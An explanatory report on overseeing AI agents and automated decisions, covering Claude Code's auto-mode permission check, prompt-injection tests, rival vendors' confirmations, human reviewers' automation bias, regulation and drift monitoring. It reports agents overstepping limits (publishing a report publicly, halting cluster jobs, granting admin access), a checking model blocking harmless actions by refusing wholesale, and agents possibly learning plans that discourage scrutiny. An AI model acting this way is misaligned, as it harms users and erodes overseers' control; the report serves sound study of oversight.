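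These limits still leave some actions that are usually fine but may be wrong in a particular case, such as publishing code to a shared server, and each of these needs a decision about whether to allow it.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of the requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them. In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative, a second model decides instead of the user. Auto mode is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

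Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reading and searching files, and anything the user has specifically allowed | none |
| 2 | writing and editing files inside the project folder | none, because the user can review and undo edits with version control |
| 3 | everything else, including shell commands, web requests and files outside the project | the checking model |

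Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as the one for Python, because they would keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the third tier.

The checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes everything else the agent wrote, so that the agent can't win approval with a claim such as "the user implicitly agreed to this earlier". The software also removes tool results, because web pages and files can contain planted instructions. A separate detector scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

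Without the results, the checking model cannot tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123", a job the user never mentioned, looked up the job ID or invented it. Anthropic also tried the alternatives. The model did worse on overeager actions when given the full conversation. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

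A third-tier action then goes through these steps:

1. The model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
2. If it does not, the model considers the same material again and reasons before it decides. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, then with what the user authorised.
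3. If it still refuses, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route instead of a way around the block.
4. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If it is running with nobody present, the session ends.

A lightweight first stage decides most cases, as in Anthropic's two-stage content filter. Returning refusals to the agent makes false alarms tolerable, because a mistaken block usually means one retry.

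### What 52 cases can establish

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by employees) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so adding it had to reduce false alarms and increase misses. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, then in 100,000 actions the second stage would prevent about 8,100 mistaken blocks and let through about ten more overreaching actions. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a miss does less damage than roughly 780 retries. That is probably true in a personal project, but not where one command could wipe a customer database.

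The figure of 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to 9 misses out of 52, and a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 9/52, n is 52, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval for the miss rate is 9.4% to 29.7%, so the check might miss as few as one overreaching action in eleven or as many as nearly one in three. By the same formula, the false positive rate is between about 0.3% and 0.5%. The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

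In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the model treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic had not found a change to the instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

### Harm in real sessions

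Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares auto mode with manual approval, using sessions from May and June that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval.

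These figures are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions, which could mislead. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At these rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would look safer despite having slightly more harmful sessions. Anthropic has not published the numbers needed to rule this out. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skills and tasks, and the comparison included only accounts that share data for training. However, the gap appeared at every level of severity, and the company's controlled trial with 1,053 paid testers also favoured auto mode. Auto mode is probably safer than approving prompts out of habit, but the session data alone would not prove it.

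The August post describes three more incidents at Anthropic, all of which auto mode blocked. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, one agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of chips. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control.

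By then Anthropic had given the checking model more facts. It now receives the state of the project before any command that could discard unsaved work, and is told whether the destination is public before code leaves the computer. Both facts come from the version-control system, not from the agent's own account. The check should now never approve sending secrets or code to outsiders, even at the user's request.

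Outside testers provided the evidence on attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic's improvements cut the miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts on each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's equivalent check. Most of that gap comes from the models rather than the checks, because with no check, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's check therefore stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

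### The test with 128 ambiguous requests

An independent test produced a far worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request had a clear goal, but the researchers deliberately left open which items it covered or how risky the job was. They then checked 253 state-changing actions against a list of what each task permitted. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded those permissions (95% range, 74% to 87%). It either did not examine these actions or accepted them as part of the request.

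The 81% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues counted every action, including the 37% that never reached the checking model because they were edits inside the project folder. The miss rate was 70% among the 160 actions that did reach it. Most of the remaining gap comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected overreach from ordinary work, where a colleague could often see that the agent had gone too far, while Ji and colleagues wrote requests in which the limit was hard to see.

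A later study suggests that the limit was often impossible to see. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. One request, for example, was to delete old files from a range of projects. The answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the request did not mention that. When the researchers added one sentence that stated the limit, the checks did much better on the same actions:

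| Product | Overreaching actions missed, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The agents also improved when told the limit, and none attempted an action outside it in 384 new runs. Telling an agent "only my own files" is therefore one of the easiest safeguards to add, but the sentences stating the limits in these runs came from the answer key, and real users will forget some of their limits.

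Using a stronger checking model did not make the check reliable. When Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 for Claude Code's check, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and the software treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, it blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions, up from 23. Results also vary by chance: in three runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's usual checking model missed 13, 10 and 16.

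Ambiguity is especially dangerous because it affects the agent and the check together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts a formula from software engineering for this kind of shared failure:

share of tasks with an uncaught error = (average agent error rate × average miss rate) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive when the agent's rate of overreach and the check's miss rate are both high on the same tasks. Suppose an agent overreaches in 2% of tasks and the check misses 10% of these errors. If the two rates were unrelated, 0.2% of tasks would end in an uncaught error. Now suppose that one task in ten is ambiguous. The agent overreaches in 11% of the ambiguous tasks and 1% of the rest, and the check misses 55% of errors in the ambiguous tasks and 5% in the rest. The average rates are still 2% and 10%, but 0.65% of tasks end in an uncaught error, more than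 three times as many. Ghanem argues that models with similar training are likely to share blind spots. A fixed rule, or a check against a record that the model did not write, can fail on different tasks.

### How other companies check actions

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft divide permission checks between software and people differently. The details below come from OpenAI's *Auto-review* and *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, and Microsoft's page on Cowork.

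| Agent | What software checks | What the user confirms or does |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with Auto-review (OpenAI) | a second agent reviews actions that would leave the sandbox | takes over after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser (OpenAI) | a model can review new websites, if the user chooses this | payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to reverse |
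| Chrome auto browse (Google) | a separate model compares each action with the user's goal | messages, web forms and changes to data; the user may have to complete payments personally |
| Copilot Cowork (Microsoft) | a risk level for medium- and high-risk actions | e-mails, Teams posts and other sensitive actions |

Codex's reviewer, unlike Claude Code's, reads the results of tool calls, which can help it catch mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, when a command cancelled a job by its number, a checking model that was given the limit but not the earlier results missed 60% of the wrong cancellations, compared with 4% when it also had the results. But planted text in those results can also reach the reviewer. Codex's reviewer also weighs how risky an action is against how clearly the user authorised it. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 overreaching actions as medium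 risk and poorly authorised, yet approved 16 of them, mostly because the damage seemed small or reversible.

Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that, in OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. A later version missed 93% of the overreaching actions in the ambiguous tasks. As with Claude Code, a published miss rate is of little use without a description of the test cases.

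Google goes further than Anthropic in limiting what its checking model can read. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that this model receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. An agent buying a T-shirt therefore cannot open the user's webmail, even if a product review contains instructions to do so.

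Confirmation before a purchase or a message is often not guaranteed, because it depends on a model recognising when to ask. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "designed to request confirmation", and Google writes that its agent "aims to ask". Google also uses a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, where the agent must always ask before entering. Microsoft plans a similar control for agents that companies build themselves. According to a September 2026 entry in its product roadmap, a company would be able to require human approval for a particular tool, such as one that sends payments, whatever the agent's instructions (Microsoft, 2026). Requiring approval for specific tools is the better design for purchases, because software can recognise a call to a payment tool without any judgement.

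Users can also switch confirmations off. Cowork's "Don't ask again" option covers similar actions for the rest of a conversation, so approving a note to a colleague might also allow an e-mail to a customer. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking before the agent reads anything to allowing every action, although the last is available only for some apps and accounts. Google holds the user responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

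### Choosing a check for an action

Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much an AI system may do alone: the consequence of an error, whether anyone can reverse it, how quickly the action must happen, how easily someone can verify it, and how exposed the system is to hostile input. He developed them for software security, but they work for other actions too:

| | Refund of €60 | Deletion of a live database | Order for a medicine |
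|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | small loss | could halt the business | could injure or kill |
| Reversible? | partly, and the shop can absorb the loss | only from a working backup | not once the patient has taken it |
| Time available | hours | days | sometimes minutes |
| Verifiable? | yes, against the order and the payment | the target is, but whether anyone still needs the data is harder | dose and allergies are, but the choice of drug needs a clinician |
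| Hostile input | likely, since the customer writes the request | possible, through files or web pages | possible, through documents from outside |

A small refund can go ahead without a person's approval, but ordinary software should first confirm that the order exists, that the amount does not exceed the price and that the money returns to the original card. The software should take these facts from the shop's records, because a customer may lie in the chat. A person should approve large refunds, and the shop can calculate the threshold. If a review costs €3 of staff time and 2% of the refunds that pass the software checks are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error saves an average of 2% of the refund amount. Review therefore saves money on refunds above €150, or above €300 if the reviewer catches only half the errors.

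An agent should not be able to delete a live database. The task is not urgent, so the agent can prepare a request and leave the deletion to an administrator with separate credentials. The request should give the database's name, number of records, date of last use and date of last successful backup test, because the command alone gives the administrator little to judge by. Software can then disconnect the database for 30 days before erasing it, so that anyone who still depends on it has time to object. A checking model adds little to these measures. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and an engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode widely, told Vorwerck that he switches it off for such work.

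The agent should only draft the order for the medicine. Fixed rules can reject a dose outside the safe range or a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, but they can't check whether the diagnosis is right or the allergy record is complete. The order needs a signature from a clinician who knows the patient, made with credentials that the agent cannot use. Time pressure is a poor reason to skip the signature, because in an emergency a clinician is usually already with the patient and can order the drug directly. The hospital should make sure that a slow or broken agent never delays that order.

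## What human reviewers catch and miss

A clinician's signature on an agent's order protects the patient only if the clinician would notice a wrong dose. In experiments, reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. How many mistakes they catch depends heavily on how much they have to read and on whether they have information that the machine lacks.

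### Approving, supervising and auditing

A lender could have an officer approve each refusal before the applicant hears of it, a supervisor watch the software's decisions during the day and pause it if something looked wrong, and an auditor compare a year's refusals.

Approval can stop an individual mistake, but it takes the most time. Supervision takes less time, but the supervisor has to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. The EDPS recounts that in 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. An audit comes too late for the first people harmed, but it can reveal patterns that no single case shows.

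In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of accumulated results. They judge both by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. By that standard, counting the outputs its staff have approved does not show an organisation whether its safeguards work.

### What a reviewer has to check

| Output | What the reviewer has to check | What is easy to miss |
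|---|---|---|
| One label, such as "fraud" | the evidence in the case against the rule | a fact that the model never received |
| A reasoned document | each claim against its source, and whether the rule applies | whatever the document leaves out |
| An image | the picture against the original or the object it shows | a small alteration, or a missing consent |
| A long chain of actions | what each action changed, and whether the user authorised it | a false assumption at an early step |

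Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to check a fraud label against the file, one minute for each of the 12 claims in a letter, and 30 seconds for each of an agent's 200 actions. The letter then takes 12 minutes to check, and the agent's work takes 100.

Few people will spend 100 minutes checking a task that they delegated to save time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on the shortcuts that experienced developers take instead. These developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

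### When adding a person improves the results

A reviewer corrects some of a system's mistakes but also spoils some of its right answers. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review improves accuracy only when

e × c > (1 − e) × s

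The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If 5% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer corrects half of them, she reduces the total number of errors only if she spoils fewer than 2.6% of the correct outputs. If 1% are wrong and she still corrects half, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread within a group. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, that would put people with AI about 6 points above people alone and 2 points below the better of people or AI alone.

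It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
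| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine, and that people who are bad at it overrule the machine at the wrong times.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second gap looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and the estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with small human checks, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong.

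Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, however, the AI gave advice and a person made the decision, which is also how most organisations set up human review. The finding on dividing work is only a correlation, but it suggests giving reviewers a separate task, such as phoning the claimant, instead of asking them to repeat the machine's work.

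Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. They can also make bad advice more persuasive. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

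### Mistakes by professionals

Expertise does not remove automation bias. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

Officials can trust a machine too much or overrule it wrongly, and *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects evidence of both problems. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but mainly to detain people recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

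Green also reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that helps them choose which families to investigate. Human reviewers can therefore catch errors, but Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is still right as a warning against assuming that reviewers will.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Laws often rely on human reviewers to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do, in an experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe how it worked:

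1. The researchers had 528 people do sums against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money.
2. They trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models used neither.
3. Each professional chose between two of these people 12 times, to hire or to lend to, with advice from a fair model, a generic model or none. Their pay depended on how one of their choices had performed.

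The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, the professionals followed both kinds equally, and neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always taking the advice.

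This weak influence was enough to change who was chosen. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. With the generic AI they favoured men, and with the fair AI the gender gap disappeared. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, partly because professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences. Reviewers who are sceptical of a system can therefore still pass on its bias and add their own.

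*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an American experiment in which reviewers followed biased advice much more closely. The 528 participants, recruited online, picked three of five applicants to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the study's purpose.

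Participants chose white and other applicants equally often when they had no advice or neutral advice. When simulated AI advice favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. It made little difference which group the advice favoured.

Differences between the two experiments may explain the gap. The Europeans were professionals, had received a warning and could lose money by choosing badly. The Americans had four minutes per job and four equally good applicants, so following the advice could not lead them to a worse applicant and was a reasonable way to break a tie.

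Racial bias in shortlisting is hard for a reviewer to detect from a single shortlist. Suppose a fair system picks two of four qualified applicants at random, and two of the four are white. It would pick both white applicants one time in six, so one all-white shortlist is weak evidence of bias. Five all-white shortlists in a row would happen by chance about once in 7,800 tries. An auditor who counts shortlists can therefore detect bias that a manager approving one of them would miss.

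One simple measure helped in the American study. Participants who first took a test of how readily they associated race with social status were 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Whether that effect would last beyond one session is unknown.

In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

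### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran the largest test of how well people review an agent's actions. It published the results in August 2026 to support making auto mode, its automated check, the default. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

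They refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
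| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Anthropic had used both and stopped every command that either flagged, it would have caught 943 commands (937 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding a person to every decision would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed, refusing only 5% of them, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Apparently, the commands that were harder for the software to catch were also harder for people.

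Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the likely cause, though testers who saw that many requests may also have worked differently from the start.

Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database was at risk. Anthropic also gave no figures from this trial for how many harmless commands each side would have refused, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, the testers' low stakes seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, since real developers with three times the testers' catch rate would catch only about 41%.

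The result applies to commands that are obviously dangerous. When other researchers used deliberately vague requests, Claude Code's check missed most of the actions that went too far, because the requests didn't make clear what the user meant. Users know what they meant, so asking them about their intentions is a better use of their attention than asking them about commands.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Plans come up less often and concern things the user cares about, such as which files to change. The difference does not prove that people catch more dangers in plans, since they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it. It would be sensible for users to approve the plan and its limits, and for software to block any action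 outside them.

Many users had stopped reviewing individual actions. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Whether agents weaken the people who oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at it. An overseer needs to understand the task, know what the agent is currently doing, and pay enough attention to notice when something is wrong. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves, which the agent now does for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it takes over more of their work.

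Tired users approve plans quickly, especially when the plans are fluent and easy to skim. If a company treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains its agents on them, the agents may learn to write plans that discourage careful reading.

The evidence for short-term fatigue is fairly good, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial is consistent with it. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who feel distant from the code they have to review, people who report thinking less critically, and early measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and self-reports do not measure how many errors someone would miss. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem.

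One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine gives people a page to judge in their own time, while an agent asks them to approve steps in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better-behaved agents will need less oversight. A reply to this is that developers often train agents on human ratings, so careless raters could teach them the wrong behaviour.

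Automated checks partly relieve fatigue by taking over the dull approvals. But they leave people with only the hardest cases and less routine practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that staff regularly do the underlying task without AI. For example, a benefits office could have each officer decide a few claims a week from the file alone.

### What regulators count as meaningful review

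EU and UK data protection rules both expect a reviewer's part in a decision to be meaningful, and *Automated individual decision-making*, the UK provision for law enforcement, sets the same test. Regulators have filled in what that requires:

- *Authority.* The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects a person to take an active and genuine part before the decision takes effect, with the power to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The EDPS adds that reviewers must not fear trouble for using that power. In some Polish job centres, managers discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding the scoring program.
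- *Competence.* Reviewers need training in the subject and in the system's weaknesses. Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, expects them to understand its output, stay alert to automation bias and be able to disregard or reverse a result.
- *Time.* The EDPS says that the time allowed should depend on the judgement required. It takes longer to decide whether a photo shows a traffic offence than whether it shows a person driving.
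- *Access to the inputs.* Dutch guidance from July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those that the algorithm left out, as Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports.

Practice falls short of these standards. A March 2026 ICO report on more than 30 employers found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies draft guidance on automated decisions, also refers to inconsistent use of meaningful human involvement. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, plans an action on recruitment in 2027.

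Records of actual overrides can expose a token review. Nobody can say in advance how many there should be, since a good system needs few, but an audit can supply the missing number:

share of errors corrected ≤ share of outputs changed / share of outputs that were wrong

If an audit finds that 4% of a system's outputs were wrong and reviewers changed only 0.5% of all outputs, the reviewers corrected at most one error in eight, regardless of their authority and training.

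Discrimination is harder to measure this way. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 makes overseers responsible for fundamental rights as well as accuracy. A reviewer of hiring software would have to apply EU discrimination law, which depends on context, rather than the provider's chosen statistical definition of fairness. When there is no agreed right answer, it is difficult to show that the software led the reviewer to a wrong one.

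The regulators' standards mostly describe the conditions for good review rather than its results. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they had the authority to refuse it and could see it on the screen.

### Ways to improve review and measure it

Planting known errors among real outputs is the most direct way to find out what reviewers catch. Anthropic's trial did this, and any organisation can do the same if it keeps the planted errors from taking effect. Suppose a benefits office plants 40 wrong decisions over a few months and its officers catch 30. The Wilson formula gives a range of about 60% to 86% for their true detection rate, which is precise enough to tell good review from a formality. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because officers may learn to spot crude fakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace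 surveillance, so an office should use the results to change workloads and training before using them to judge individuals.

A reviewer can also record her own decision before she sees the machine's. This keeps the machine's answer from anchoring hers and produces the independent judgements that learning to defer requires. But she has to do the whole task, so the method saves no time and is more practical for a sample. If an office receives 10,000 claims a month and officers judge 200 of them this way, at ten minutes each, the work takes about 33 hours.

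Sending reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases is often the largest improvement. An officer with six hours to approve 1,000 outputs has about 22 seconds for each. If software refers only the 60 most doubtful ones, she has six minutes for each. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 are wrong and 25 of those are among the 60. If she catches 10% of errors when rushed and 60% when she has time, she finds five errors by reviewing all 1,000 outputs and 15 by reviewing only the 60. Nobody looks at the other 25 errors, so the office still needs to audit a sample of the outputs that were not referred.

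For agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest showing the user a complete piece of work instead of every step. This works for edits the user can undo, but a payment needs approval before it goes out.

Limiting workload through breaks, rotation and shifts could keep reviewers closer to their early performance, but that was only 17% in Anthropic's trial. Targets may matter more than tiredness. The EDPS notes that Robodebt staff had performance targets that rewarded the number of debt notices, not their accuracy. Reviewers who are paid by volume are likely to approve nearly everything.

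Appeals can catch mistakes that every internal review would miss, because the affected person may know something that is not in the file. But few people appeal. If 1,000 people are wrongly refused, 10% appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the agency corrects 80 decisions and leaves 920 wrong. Green also objects that a right to human review after a decision puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Appeals are most useful as a sign of a wider fault, if the agency acts on them.

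### Requiring review, and who takes the blame

The best case for requiring a human reviewer is that rules cannot cover every situation. A caseworker can consider hardship that no form covers. The experiments support review where the reviewer has knowledge that the system lacks. In Michigan, fraud findings held up better when an investigator had seen them. People can also ask a named official for reasons.

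Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise the discretion of officials, and seven call for "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely. In his view, such policies let governments adopt faulty systems by promising that someone will catch the errors, and then leave low-level staff to take the blame.

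In his examples, courts and a county government treated human review as a reason to accept an automated tool. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing partly because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. Allegheny County said that its screening tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff could use their discretion.

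As an alternative, Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, give evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. Public approval would be slow for minor systems, and the public could approve a bad one. But the demand for evidence is sound and takes little work to meet, since testing reviewers on a few dozen planted errors would provide much of it.

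A law that requires a human reviewer should also require the agency to measure what the reviewer catches. If reviewers catch most serious errors and rarely change a good decision to a bad one, the review is worth its cost. If not, the agency should follow the European Data Protection Supervisor's advice for systems whose operators rely heavily on the output, and treat the software as if it decided alone. The agency would then have to fix the system or stop using it, and could not blame the reviewer who approved the decision.

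## Monitoring systems after deployment

A system can perform worse after launch than it did in testing, even if nobody changes it, because the cases it receives change. Researchers call this change in cases *drift*. Monitoring is meant to catch drift, but this is difficult when the correct answers become known months later or never.

### How a classifier's cases change

Take the benefits agency's classifier that flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. After launch, its cases can change in several ways:

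- *Inputs.* A factory closes, and many more people in their fifties claim. If the classifier learned mostly from younger claimants, it may make more errors.
- *Base rate.* Fraud falls from 1% of claims to 0.5%, but fraudulent and honest claims each look the same as before. The classifier still flags 90% of one group and 5% of the other, but the share of its flags that are right falls from about 15% to 8%.
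- *Link between input and outcome.* Fraudsters learn to imitate honest claims, so a claim that used to be safe now carries more risk. This is known as *concept drift*.

Organisations mostly monitor a system's inputs, because this doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Only two of the sources reviewed in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) include monitoring for concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that monitoring inputs gives no signal of such a change if the inputs stay the same.

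Monitoring inputs also produces false alarms because, as *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) notes, a change in inputs does not necessarily make a model less accurate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a method designed not to raise an alarm when a change does not worsen the model's performance.

### The population stability index

Lenders cannot check a prediction of default until the borrower has had time to default, often a year. Until then, they check whether current applicants still resemble those on whom they built the model, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain. The usual measure is the *population stability index* (PSI). An analyst sorts applicants into bins, for example by score, and calculates

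PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where e is the share of applicants in a bin when the lender built the model, a is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Risk score | Share at launch (e) | Share now (a) | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.194 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher is a major shift. The lender in the table should find out why it has more high-risk applicants.

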